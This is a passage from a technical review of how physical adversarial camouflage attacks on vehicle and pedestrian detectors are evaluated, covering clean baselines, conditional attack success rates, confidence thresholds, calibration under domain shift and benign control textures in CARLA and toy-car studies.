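| Deformable DETR | 80.3 | – | 58.8 | 82.7 |
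| PVT | – | 90.4 | 73.1 | 82.8 |

Faster R-CNN finds nearly every clean car in one study and not much more than half in another. Detectors with the same name can differ in size, which may explain a few points of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the choice of images. Liang and colleagues photographed an Audi e-tron every 2° around the car from eight elevations between 0° and 60°. Their main comparison appears to use a single distance, 10 metres, at sunset. Lyu and colleagues used the same car under 16 combinations of sun height and fog. The *R-PGA* grid has six weather settings and includes elevations up to an overhead view.

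The detectors also rank differently in the two studies. Among the five detectors common to both, the transformer-based PVT is almost last in Liang and colleagues' study and second in *R-PGA*. PVT scored 17 points lower on the harder set of images, while Faster R-CNN scored 39 points lower.

### Elevation, distance and weather

Liang and colleagues break down YOLOv3's clean score by condition, which shows where it fails. The table shows AP@0.5 at five of their eight elevations, for ordinary paint and for two camouflages from 2021, FCA and the one from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS).

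| Elevation | Ordinary paint | DAS | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.57 | 93.37 | 93.37 |
| 15° | 98.23 | 93.37 | 65.75 |
| 30° | 96.24 | 95.58 | 39.78 |
| 45° | 85.42 | 73.48 | 10.50 |
| 60° | 45.30 | 45.30 | 3.31 |

Up to 30° the detector hardly ever fails on a clean car. At 60° it loses more than half of its score, a drop that the average over all eight elevations, 90.17, obscures. The car scores 45.30 at 60° both with the DAS texture and in ordinary paint, so the low score does not show that the texture defeats YOLOv3 from above.

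Liang and colleagues observe that camouflage works better from higher up, and they attribute this to the unpainted tyres disappearing from view as the camera rises. The trend holds in their data even after allowing for the falling baseline. The relative drop for FCA grows from 4% at 0° to 59% at 30°, 88% at 45° and 93% at 60°. In percentage points, the drop peaks at 75 at 45° and falls to 42 at 60°, because the baseline at 60° is only 45%.

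Steep views could explain part of the low baselines in *R-PGA*, which uses ten pitch angles evenly spaced from 0° to 90°, four of them 60° or steeper. Applying the clean scores of Liang and colleagues to these angles, with interpolation where needed, gives an average of roughly 74 if YOLOv3 keeps its 60° score at steeper angles, and about 60 if it detects nothing above 60°. By this rough estimate, viewpoint alone could account for 17 to 30 of the 38 points that separate the two studies.

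Averaged over the elevations, YOLOv3's clean score is lowest at the nearest distance, 5 metres, where it is only 60.4. The car may overfill the frame at that range, especially when seen from above. The score is 90.5 at 7.5 metres and declines slowly to 84.3 at 15 metres, as expected when the car shrinks in the image. A quarter of the images in the *R-PGA* grid are at 5 metres.

Of the five weather settings, only fog lowers the clean score substantially, to 79.0. The other four scores lie between 90.2 and 94.0, and the score at night is as high as at noon. YOLOv3 is weakest on clean cars in two conditions, at 5 metres and in fog, and in both the DAS texture raises its score, by 3.3 and 2.7 points respectively. This fits the earlier account of rescues, since a pattern is most likely to help the detector where it already missed many cars.

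The car was still recognisable in most of the frames where YOLOv3 failed. *R-PGA* ran two stronger models, DINO and GLIP, on the same test images, and they scored 89.9 and 93.9 on the clean car, compared with 52.5 for YOLOv3. A researcher can therefore keep steep and foggy views in the test and avoid a clean baseline near 50% by attacking a stronger detector.

### Forty-eight detectors on the same frames

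Differences in results between papers can come from the detectors or from the images chosen. In PADetBench, Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by running 48 detectors on identical frames. For each camouflage, they rendered three cars at three locations, in ten weather conditions, from two camera heights, eight directions and five distances, for a total of 7,200 images. They rendered the same views of the cars in ordinary paint as a control. The full benchmark has 23 attacks on cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, and more than 8,000 evaluations.

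They prefer mAR50, an average of recall, arguing that it is closer than average precision to what an evasion attack tries to change. On clean cars it ranges from 0.746 for DETR to 0.985 for YOLOv6, with a median of about 0.96, so a typical COCO-trained detector has little trouble with a clean CARLA car under these conditions.

Eight of the 48 detectors have a clean recall below 0.9. One is DETR, and the other seven belong to the Faster R-CNN family. Faster R-CNN itself, a standard victim model in the camouflage literature, has a clean recall of 0.846, lower than 45 of the other 47 detectors.

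Average precision on the same clean frames is lower than recall, and the detectors rank in a different order. DINO has a clean recall of 0.975 but a clean mAP50 of 0.78, so it finds almost every car but ranks some false alarms above true detections. Lian and colleagues describe the 50 in mAP50 as a confidence threshold, whereas researchers normally use it for an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5. If they followed the usual convention in practice, no detector's clean score exceeds 0.28 when precision is averaged over stricter overlap thresholds as well, from 0.5 to 0.95.

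Part of that shortfall may come from a difference in labelling. A simulator can compute a car's ground-truth box by projecting a three-dimensional box into the image, which leaves a margin around the car's visible outline. A detector trained on tight, human-drawn boxes would then have lower overlap scores on every car, even those it recognised correctly. In that case, the clean baseline would measure the labelling difference as well as the domain shift.

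Lian and colleagues include a quiz in which readers try to pick out the simulated pictures from a set where every picture is simulated. The quiz fairly demonstrates how realistic CARLA can look to people, but it is no guide to how well a given detector will do, since DETR and YOLOv6 performed differently on the same pictures.

### Weak baselines and high success rates

Detectors with low clean recall also appear more vulnerable to ACTIVE, a 2023 camouflage that is the strongest in the car tests. Based on the figures that Lian and colleagues published, ACTIVE removes between 49% and 69% of clean recall from each of the eight detectors with a clean recall below 0.9, and between 1% and 50% from each of the other 40.

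These percentages are drops relative to each detector's clean performance, so they already exclude most of the cars it missed on clean frames. The weak detectors therefore lose a larger share of the cars they could find. They may have been less certain about the cars in the clean frames, or the design of Faster R-CNN detectors may make them both worse on rendered frames and easier to fool. Comparing 48 ready-made detectors cannot separate these explanations.

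A high clean score does not guarantee robustness. FCOS and VarifocalNet have almost the same clean recall, 0.981 and 0.977, but ACTIVE reduces FCOS's recall by 5% and VarifocalNet's by 50%. Lian and colleagues also note that the best detectors on ordinary benchmarks are not always the hardest to attack. They find YOLO models, EfficientNet, RTMDet and DDQ the most resistant.

Some of the researchers' success rates against pedestrians were negative, which means the detector found more people with the adversarial pattern than without it. The researchers suggest that an eye-catching pattern can make a person easier to detect. Success rates against pedestrians mostly stayed below 20%, which the researchers think is largely because the attacks on people use flat patches, while those on cars cover a three-dimensional surface.

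Bad weather does not necessarily inflate reported attack success if the formula divides by clean performance. When Lian and colleagues repeated some tests on YOLOv7 without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances, the attacks became more effective. Fog and distance blur the camouflage as well as the car. With an unconditional miss rate, the same conditions could instead raise reported attack success, because that rate also counts cars the detector would have missed without the camouflage.

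### Photographs of model cars are a shifted domain too

Most researchers can't afford to repaint a real car, so they print the camouflage and stick it on a toy. A toy car on a table differs from the cars in COCO in its background, its fine detail and the way a lens blurs close objects, so photographs of it are an imperfect real-world benchmark for judging the simulator.

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* used 144 phone photographs of a toy car, taken from eight directions, three angles and two distances in three settings. Every detection percentage it reports for this test corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 144, so P@0.5 seems to be a simple detection rate here.

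| Detector | Clean toy car found | Camouflaged toy car found | Drop in points | Drop in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 144 | 133 | 7.64 | 19.49 |
| SSD | 130 | 81 | 34.03 | 15.73 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98 | 64 | 23.62 | 23.93 |
| Mask R-CNN | 135 | 79 | 38.89 | 19.03 |

Faster R-CNN missed the clean toy in 46 of the 144 photographs, a clean detection rate of 68.06%, compared with 86.04% in CARLA. The other three detectors did better on the photographs than in CARLA. Three of the four classifiers did much worse on the photographs, with ResNet-152 falling from 73.51% in CARLA to 41.67%. So even within one study, real photographs were easier than rendered frames for some models and harder for others.

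Later papers report different clean scores for YOLOv3 on toy cars. Lyu and colleagues took 96 pictures of a 1:12 Audi e-tron and obtained a clean AP of 70.5, almost the same as their 71.2 in CARLA. In *R-PGA*, YOLOv3 scored 91.3 on about 1,200 photographs of a 1:24 Audi Q5, with little difference between strong and weak light, but 52.5 in CARLA.

The second result suggests that steep views alone do not explain YOLOv3's failures in the simulator, and that the rendering or the simulated scene also makes the cars harder to detect. The Q5 photographs come from pitch angles of 30° and 60°. If the two angles count equally, the score at 60° must have been at least about 83, even if the score at 30° was perfect. In the CARLA images of Liang and colleagues, YOLOv3 scored 45.3 at the same elevation. The distances are comparable once scaled up, at 5 to 12 metres, but the cars and backgrounds differ,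 so this is not a clean measurement.

Different clean scores also complicate claims that an attack carries over from simulation to reality. The *R-PGA* camouflage lowers YOLOv3's AP by 50 points in CARLA and by 63 points in photographs of the toy, so it looks more effective in the photographs. Measured as a share of the clean score, the ranking reverses, with a 96% drop in CARLA and a 69% drop on the toy. The views also differ between the two tests, so neither comparison isolates the effect of moving from rendered images to photographs.

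### How SSD lost its reputation for robustness

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* concludes from its CARLA results that SSD is the most robust of its four detectors, and proposes to look for the parts of SSD's design that resist attack. In the toy-car photographs, however, SSD lost 34.03 points, more than twice its loss in CARLA and the second-largest loss of the four. The paper acknowledges this reversal and leaves it for further study.

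SSD's lower clean score in CARLA explains little of why its score fell less there than on the toy. The relative drop, which accounts for the clean score, was also smallest for SSD in CARLA, at 19.3%. If SSD had lost the same 19.3% of its clean detections on the toy, the drop would have been about 17 points, roughly half the actual drop. The rest must have another cause, such as the different car, the printed pattern or the choice of views.

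The claim did not hold consistently even within the simulator. The paper tested three older camouflages on the same detectors. Under one of them, MeshAdv, SSD lost 15.1 points, Faster R-CNN lost 14.2 and Mask R-CNN lost 8.4. Because the ranking of the detectors changes with the camouflage and reverses in photographs, it does not support a conclusion about SSD's architecture.

### One camouflage against three clean baselines

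The mistake is easier to make when comparing papers, because their clean rows are in different places. Three of the studies above tested FCA and ACTIVE on YOLOv3 in CARLA. The table gives their AP@0.5 results in percent.

| Study | Ordinary paint | FCA | Relative drop, FCA | ACTIVE | Relative drop, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 71.2 | 58.1 | 18% | 47.3 | 34% |
| Liang and colleagues | 90.2 | 52.6 | 42% | 32.2 | 64% |
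| *R-PGA* | 52.5 | 49.8 | 5% | 19.3 | 63% |

FCA lowered YOLOv3's AP by very different amounts in the three studies, but the scores under attack, all between 50 and 58, make it look about equally effective. In *R-PGA*, the texture lowered AP by less than 3 points, and nearly all of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score came from the detector's weakness on clean frames.

For ACTIVE the impression is reversed. Scores of 32.2 and 19.3 suggest that it worked much better in the second of these two studies, yet in both it removed just under two thirds of the clean score. (Another table in *R-PGA* lists 34.6 for ACTIVE on YOLOv3 and 19.3 for a rival called DTA. Its column headings appear to be out of order.)

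FCA is slightly stronger than DTA in the tests by Liang and colleagues but clearly weaker in the other two studies. Unequal clean baselines cannot explain this disagreement, because both textures have the same baseline within each study. The mix of views probably explains it, since some patterns work better than others from a given height.

### When the clean baseline is high enough

If a detector finds 98% of clean cars, the 2% it misses can inflate the unconditional miss rate by at most 2 points, ignoring any cars it finds only when they are camouflaged. This is too little to affect the conclusion for a camouflage that hides most of the cars.

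The low-elevation results of Liang and colleagues are of this kind. From 0° to 30°, YOLOv3 scores at least 96.2 on the clean car, and their own camouflage lowers the score to 12.5 or less, a drop of at least 85 points at every elevation. Domain shift could account for about 4 points of those misses. Someone who doubts that the attack would work on a real road needs a different objection, such as that printed paint does not reflect light the way the simulated texture does.

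A detector's clean performance has to be high in the conditions where the attack supposedly succeeds. It can average 90 over all elevations and still be 45 at the steepest one, so a paper that reports only the average can hide poor performance on the hard views. The researcher can render clean frames for every combination of view and weather with little extra work, because the simulation has to cover those views anyway.

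The clean recall a detector needs also depends on the size of the claimed effect. In the PADetBench results of Lian and colleagues, YOLOv6 has a clean recall of 0.985, the best of all 48 detectors, and a recall of 0.968 under the ACTIVE attack. It missed 1.5% of the cars before the attack and 3.2% during it, so almost half of the misses under attack could have occurred with ordinary paint. Even with this high clean recall, the unconditional miss rate under attack is nearly twice the relative drop in recall of 1.7%.

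## Low-confidence clean detections and the choice of threshold

Conditional ASR excludes frames in which the victim misses the clean car, but it treats all the remaining frames alike, whether the clean car scored 0.51 or 0.99. A detector that gives rendered cars low confidence scores may detect all of them in clean frames and still miss them under a very weak attack.

### The margin

Let $C$ be the confidence score of the clean car in a frame, $A$ its score under attack, and $t$ the score threshold. If no box has the right class and enough overlap with the car, the score counts as zero. The margin is $m = C - t$, the amount the score can fall before the detection disappears. Then

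$$\text{conditional ASR} = P(A < t \mid C \ge t) = P(C - A > m \mid m \ge 0)$$

The attack succeeds in a frame when it lowers the score by more than the margin. A high conditional ASR can therefore come from a strong attack or from a victim with a small margin.

Suppose a texture lowers every score by 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. Clean scores between 0.55 and 0.65 fall to between 0.35 and 0.45, so the conditional ASR is 100%. Clean scores between 0.8 and 0.95 fall to between 0.6 and 0.75, so the conditional ASR is zero. The victim detects every clean car in both cases, so the clean detection rate can't be used to tell them apart.

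A real texture lowers some scores more than others. Many detectors compute the score by mapping an internal number, the log-odds, to the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a score of 0.60 down to 0.36, but a score of 0.95 only down to 0.87. To reach 0.5, the attack has to lower the log-odds by 0.41 for the score of 0.60 and by 2.94 for the score of 0.95, about seven times as much. The margin above 0.5 is only 4.5 times as large for the higher score, so comparing margins understates how much harder confident detections are to suppress.

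A detector can have a high clean AP and still score objects only slightly above the confidence threshold. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. YOLOv3's clean AP of 96 or more at low elevations in CARLA shows that it ranked nearly all the cars above its false alarms, but not whether the cars scored 0.9 or 0.55.

### When conditioning keeps only the easy frames

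Low margins make conditional ASR overstate an attack's strength, but conditioning on clean detection can also make ASR understate it. If rendering makes the difficult views undetectable but doesn't affect the easy ones, only the frames with the largest margins remain. The attack then looks weaker than it would on photographs, where the detector also finds the difficult cars, but with small margins.

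The table gives an example with 100 views, 50 easy and 50 hard, a threshold of 0.5, and a texture that lowers every score by 0.2. It compares photographs with two imaginary renderers. Renderer A lowers scores by 0.15 on the hard views only, and renderer B lowers them by 0.25 on all views.

| | Photographs | Renderer A | Renderer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score, easy views | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
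| Clean score, hard views | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Clean cars found | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Attacked score, easy views | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Attacked score, hard views | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Conditional ASR | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Both renderers give a clean detection rate of 50%, but the conditional ASR is far too low with one and far too high with the other. A reader therefore cannot determine the direction of the error from the clean detection rate alone.

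Conditional ASR can rise or fall when the images change. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, pasted adversarial patches onto people in photographs and calculated ASR only on images in which the model detected the person with a plain gray patch in place. They optimised a separate patch for each model on everyday photographs, then tested it on similar images and on street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving company.

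Two of the detectors, YOLO11s and YOLO26s, had almost the same clean accuracy as each other, about 95% on the everyday photographs and 75% on the street scenes. From the photographs to the street scenes, the conditional ASR rose from 78.3% to 86.1% for YOLO11s but fell from 65.3% to 38.7% for YOLO26s. Selection is only one possible cause, because each model had its own patch and some patches may have transferred better to street scenes. Still, the clean accuracies alone gave no reason to expect the ASR to move in opposite directions.

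### Counting the clean detections in FCA's distance table

A table in the 2021 paper on FCA, the full-body car camouflage, shows conditional ASR rising just as the detector starts to miss clean cars. Wang and colleagues rendered the car against a plain background at six distances, six camera elevations from 0° to 50°, and 120 directions. They tested YOLOv5 on these 4,320 images and reported the ASR for each combination of distance and 45° sector around the car, giving 48 cells of 90 images each.

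The percentages show that the denominator is often smaller than 90. In the sector from 0° to 45°, for example, the ASR at distance 5 is 84.27%, which would be 75.84 cars out of 90. The paper's definition of ASR suggests that the denominator is instead the number of clean detections. If so, it is a whole number no larger than 90, which is enough to recover the counts behind three of the cells in that sector.

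| Distance | Published ASR | Implied flips and clean detections | Flips as a share of all 90 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.27% | 75 of 89 | 83% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 59 of 86 | 66% |
| 15 | 80.85% | 38 of 47 | 42% |
| 20 | 100% | cannot be determined | – |

These counts are not in the paper but are calculated from its published percentages. The calculation assumes that 68.6% means 68.60%, because 24/35 and 35/51 also round to 68.6%. This assumption fits the rest of the table, which gives two decimals except where it drops a final zero, as in 87.5%.

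A further check supports the assumption about the denominator. All 27 entries below 100% in the table match a fraction with a denominator of 90 or less, although only about a quarter of all two-decimal percentages do. This also settles, for this table at least, whether Wang and colleagues divided by all vehicles or only by those detected when clean.

From distance 10 to distance 15, the number of clean detections falls from 86 to 47. The camouflage removes 21 fewer detections at the longer distance, but the ASR rises by 12 points. The ASR rises between these distances in seven of the eight sectors. Where the percentages determine the number of clean detections, that number is 86 or 90 at distance 10 and 47, 51 or 59 at distance 15.

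A cell of 100% could mean 90 out of 90 or 1 out of 1. Seven of the eight cells at distance 20 are 100%, so the apparently perfect results at the longest distance may rest on very few cars. Wang and colleagues left out distances beyond 10 when they tested partly hidden cars, because the car became too small in the image.

They interpret the lower ASR at distances 5, 10 and 15 as a sign that the detector is more robust there. The rise in ASR from 10 to 15 has at least two other possible explanations. A car that is barely large enough to detect probably has a confidence score only slightly above the threshold, so a smaller drop is enough to make the detector miss it. Or the 47 views that survive at distance 15 may be ones in which the camouflage already worked well at distance 10.

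Given the published totals, the second explanation could account for the whole rise. The views are the same at each distance, and the camouflage failed on 27 of the 86 cars detected at distance 10. If all 47 views were among those 86, their ASR at distance 10 could have been anywhere from 43% (20 of 47) to 100%. Comparing the same 47 views at both distances would show how much their ASR changed, but that requires the results for each image.

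### Data that would separate the two effects

To tell whether conditioning overstates or understates an attack's success, a researcher needs the clean and attacked scores for every frame, including scores below the threshold. Detectors can output these if the user sets a very low cut-off. For example, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) kept every box that YOLOv8x scored at 0.001 or more.

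With these scores, the researcher can calculate the conditional ASR separately for small, medium and large margins. The researcher also needs the distribution of clean scores on photographs taken from similar viewpoints. Conditioning probably overstates the attack's success if the rendered cars that the victim model detects have smaller margins than the photographed ones, and probably understates it if they have larger margins.

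The same numbers can be used for a rough correction. Suppose a texture hides 80% of the cars that score between 0.5 and 0.7 when clean, 30% of those between 0.7 and 0.9, and 5% of those above 0.9. If 60%, 30% and 10% of the rendered detections fall into these groups, the conditional ASR is 57.5%. If the shares on photographs are 10%, 30% and 60%, the same success rates within each group give a conditional ASR of 20%.

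This correction needs only clean photographs, so nobody has to print the texture. It assumes that the texture affects detection of a rendered car and a photographed car in the same way if they have the same clean score, which may be false if the high scores come from different views. It also fails if one of the groups contains almost no rendered cars.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a neighbouring field. It examines whether methods for explaining a detector's output work equally well on different driving datasets, and it treats the detector's confidence as a possible confounder because confidence alone could produce an apparent difference between datasets.

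*Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a study of printed patches, used a simpler rule. It counted a result as valid only if the object scored at least 0.3 higher with a patch of random noise than with the adversarial one, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would not count as a success. The rule cannot have applied to every entry in the paper's table, because a tennis racket with the smallest adversarial patch scored 0.874, and the random-noise score would have had to exceed the maximum of 1. The rule makes sense mainly for checking low scores, where the patch might have hidden too much of the object.

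### Confidence scores under domain shift

Margins are harder to predict when a detector is poorly calibrated on unfamiliar images. A detector is calibrated when its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, calibration often breaks down under domain shift. Scores may become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. If correct boxes receive scores that are too low, a fixed threshold discards some of them.

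The usual measure of calibration is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It groups boxes with similar scores, positions and sizes, then averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct boxes. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) reports it for two detectors, including on Sim10K, which has 10,000 synthetic images with labelled cars. Cityscapes, like KITTI, consists of photographs of real roads. The table gives D-ECE followed by AP@0.5, both in percent.

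| Trained on | Tested on | FCOS | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10K | Sim10K | 12.90 / 87.45 | 7.51 / 89.85 |
| Sim10K | Cityscapes | 9.51 / 45.18 | 7.28 / 49.65 |
| KITTI | KITTI | 9.54 / 94.54 | 6.31 / 96.76 |
| KITTI | Cityscapes | 7.53 / 38.11 | 12.93 / 29.93 |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 9.40 / 70.48 | 9.74 / 71.03 |

Moving from synthetic images to photographs cut AP almost in half, but calibration error fell for FCOS and barely changed for Deformable DETR. Moving from KITTI to Cityscapes lowered calibration error for FCOS and doubled it for Deformable DETR. Calibration error therefore does not reliably rise when accuracy falls.

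*Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on simulated images from Sim10K had much worse calibration on Cityscapes than one trained on Cityscapes. In the later figures, FCOS has nearly the same calibration error on Cityscapes after either kind of training (9.51 and 9.40). The 2021 paper grouped boxes by score alone, which may explain part of the difference.

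*TeST* (2022) measured D-ECE after adapting detectors to new images with three methods. With two of them, D-ECE was higher after adapting from Sim10K to Cityscapes (13.2 and 15.6) than after any of the three adaptations that started from Cityscapes photographs. With the paper's own method, it was 8.9, about the same as for the other adaptations.

A low calibration error does not imply a large margin. A detector that gives every box on a rendered car a score of 0.55, and is right 55% of the time, has perfect calibration but almost no margin at a threshold of 0.5. Calibration error can also be low when detection is poor. In the 2023 study, FCOS trained on photographs had a calibration error of 1.54% on clip art and 11.88% on photographs, although its mAP was 14.57 on clip art and 59.68 on photographs. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) also reports its lowest calibration error on clip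 art, at 5.5%, compared with 8.5% and 8.7% on two sets of street photographs. For an attack test, the distribution of clean scores is more useful than the calibration error.

These synthetic-to-real results also run in the opposite direction from an attack test, where a detector trained on real images is run on simulated ones. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) gives a little evidence closer to that case. It examined the pretrained model used for both the FCA and *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* camouflages and found that accuracy dropped rapidly once the camera was more than 45° above the car. From directly above, the model labelled the car a "cell phone", even with a threshold of 0.9. The detector was confident in the wrong label, so lowering the threshold would have recovered the car only if the discarded boxes included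 a low-scoring one labelled "car".

Changes in weather and location seem more often to push scores below the threshold. In a 2023 study summarised by Taylor and colleagues, Oksuz and colleagues chose a detector's thresholds using one set of driving photographs, then tested it at those thresholds on another. It missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of the boxes it reported were wrong.

### One threshold in different weather

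Taylor and colleagues measured how much a suitable threshold depends on conditions, using a COCO-trained YOLOv8x and photographs from two driving datasets. They chose the highest threshold at which the detector missed no more than 20% of the objects on average, with a small correction for the number of calibration images. With a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. In the other dataset, with a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog.

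Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate back to about 20%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in the dataset with fog, rain, snow and sand. It produced 43 to 117 per image at night in the other dataset, the upper end of which is too many for any practical driving system to act on.

An attack study that applies a threshold of 0.5 throughout tests the texture against different margins in noon, fog and night scenes. If the ASR is higher at night, the texture may work better in the dark, or the cars' clean confidence scores may already have been closer to 0.5. Adjusting the threshold in each condition to equalise clean detection does not fully solve this, because two conditions with the same detection rate can still have different margins. It would also test the attack at a threshold that a real car might never use.

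Attack studies often use a default or conventional threshold. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, used 0.30 because it was standard for the detectors in the TensorFlow collection, and *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) used the same value because it was the default in another software package. Liang, Luo and Yuan followed the convention for each type of detector, using 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for those that search for an object named in text. These values may suit photographs, but they were not chosen for the scores detectors give rendered cars.

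### What a threshold sweep measures

Researchers can show how much a result depends on the threshold by repeating the calculation at several thresholds. The results will also depend on whether they recompute which cars count as detected in the clean images each time. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence scores of 50 cars from 0.55 to 0.35 and those of another 50 from 0.90 to 0.70.

| Threshold | Clean cars found | ASR among the 100 cars found at 0.5 | ASR among cars found at this threshold |
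|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed set of cars, the ASR cannot fall as the threshold rises, because any attacked score below 0.5 is also below 0.6. It can fall if the set is recomputed at each threshold, because a higher threshold also removes the cars with the weakest clean detections from the denominator. Only the recomputed set matches the definition of conditional ASR at each threshold.

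In the sweep by Liang, Luo and Yuan, conditional ASR rose with the score threshold for all six detectors. They condition on the images in which the model found the person behind the gray patch, but do not say whether they recomputed that set at each threshold. If they kept it fixed, the rise was inevitable. If they recomputed it, the higher thresholds must have raised ASR more by shrinking the margin of the remaining detections than they lowered it by excluding weak ones.

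*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) compares two confidence thresholds on a single image, using an attack that adds noise step by step. From about step 75 of 90, the detector reported no objects at a threshold of 0.50 but still reported inaccurate detections at 0.25. On another image, with overlapping objects, the attack took about 580 steps to hide everything at 0.50. A study that stopped earlier could have reported success or failure depending on the threshold and the image.

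The effect of the threshold reverses when an attack is meant to make the detector report an object that is not there. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) places pictures on the road in CARLA, distorted to look like solid objects from an approaching car. It counts a frame as a success only if the detector is fooled with a "detection accuracy" above 80%, which the paper describes as a way to restrict the test to confident predictions.

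RetinaNet had the lowest baseline accuracy of the four detectors Shuvo and Hossain tested, at 65% to 75% compared with 85% to 95% for the others. It also appeared the hardest to fool, scoring 0.274 on their summary measure of attack success over distance, compared with 0.524 to 0.714 for the others. They attribute the low score to RetinaNet's weak baseline rather than to resistance to the attack. If they had been trying to hide a car, the same weakness would probably have made RetinaNet look unusually vulnerable.

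### Margins in box overlap

A detection can also be close to failing because its box barely overlaps the car enough to count. If the clean box has an IoU of 0.52 and the rule requires 0.5, a slight shift in the box can turn a hit into a miss even if the confidence score stays at 0.95. Rendered frames may have many such cases if the simulator's ground-truth boxes are loose.

Besides detectors, Liang, Luo and Yuan tested vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box and have no score threshold. When they raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional ASR for Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model still drew a box in every image. For PaliGemma 2-3B, which usually failed by giving no box, the rate rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%.

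A sweep over score thresholds would not reveal this kind of fragility. Recording the IoU of the clean and attacked boxes in each frame requires no extra computation, since the researcher must already calculate it to decide whether the detector found the car.

### Flicker and consecutive misses

In a video, small changes in the camera's position slightly change the pixels and therefore the detector's confidence score. A car whose score is near the threshold is then detected in one frame and missed in the next. This can happen with ordinary paint, and even a harmless repaint can change which frames are affected.

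*Breaking the Illusion* reports a mean confidence of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a bottle with a small adversarial patch. If a clean rendered car's scores were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, about 31% of its frames would score below a threshold of 0.5. With a mean of 0.85 and the same standard deviation, about 0.02% would.

A single missed frame rarely matters to a driving system that tracks objects over time, because the tracker can carry the car's last known position forward. A stricter test therefore counts an attack as successful only if the detector misses the car in several consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second, three misses in a row last 0.15 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres.

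If a detector missed a car in 31% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss the car in any given three consecutive frames only 3% of the time. But over 100 frames, about the length of the camera paths that Phute and colleagues used, the chance of at least one run of three misses would be almost 90%, even without an attack. Requiring five misses in a row would reduce that chance to about 17%.

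Real misses are not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs more common than this calculation suggests. A rule about consecutive misses also does not help with a car that scores a steady 0.48 throughout a foggy approach, because the detector misses it in every frame.

The researcher therefore has to apply the same rule to the clean video. A run of misses under attack can count as a flip for the whole sequence only if the detector has no such run on the car in ordinary paint, along the same path and in the same weather. A clean video whose longest run is two misses passes a three-miss rule with almost no margin, so the length of the longest clean run is worth reporting too.

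## Benign repainting as a control

Test images of a car in ordinary paint show how often the victim detector fails on an unaltered car, but not how often it would fail after a repaint that wasn't designed to fool it. An adversarial texture differs from ordinary paint because it looks strange and because an optimiser chose it, so a comparison with ordinary paint measures both effects together.

An unusual pattern could reduce detection a good deal even if it was not designed to. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *CCA*, report 43,867 cars in COCO's training images, and few of those cars are likely to be covered in coloured squares. A rendered car already differs from the photographs in its light and surface detail, and an odd pattern may move it further from anything the detector learned. If the detector barely recognised the rendered car before it was repainted, many patterns could make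 it fail.

A researcher can separate the two effects by rendering every view a third time with a benign control texture, a repaint or patch of comparable size that nobody optimised against a detector. The difference in detector performance between ordinary paint and the control estimates the effect of unusual paint, and the difference between the control and the attack estimates the additional effect of optimisation.

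### Random mosaics on a black car

A 2020 experiment in CARLA made this comparison on a larger scale than most later studies. It tested Light-Head R-CNN, a faster relative of Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO. The clean case was a black car. The researchers covered the car in mosaics (grids of coloured squares) and searched for one that would make the detector miss or mislabel the car. They compared the mosaic they found with 100 random ones over 96 test views. In the table, 1 would be perfect detection.

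| Texture | Detection | Drop from black paint |
|---|---|---|
| Black paint | 0.91 | – |
| Random patterns with smooth colour changes | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Random mosaics, average | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Searched pattern | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Random mosaics produced 0.34 of the 0.52 drop, or about 65%, and the search added only 0.18. If the table showed only the first and last rows, a reader would credit the whole drop to the search.

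With the smooth patterns as the control, unusual paint accounts for 0.03 of the drop and the search for 0.49. Optimisation's share is then 94%, compared with 35% when the random mosaics are the control. The random mosaics are the better match, since the searched pattern was also a mosaic. But cars covered in smoothly blended colours must be about as rare in COCO as cars covered in squares, and the smooth patterns hardly changed detection, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the drop with mosaics. The mosaics' hard edges may be responsible, perhaps because they break up the outlines of the windows and doors.

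The average score of the 100 random mosaics also doesn't show how much the scores vary. Suppose they were normally distributed around 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.08. About 1 random mosaic in 80 would then score 0.39 or lower, and an attacker could match the search by trying 100 mosaics and keeping the best. With a standard deviation of 0.03, practically none would score that low. The average measures the effect of a typical random mosaic, but judging whether the search was worthwhile also requires the spread.

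### Accuracy that rises under a harmless picture

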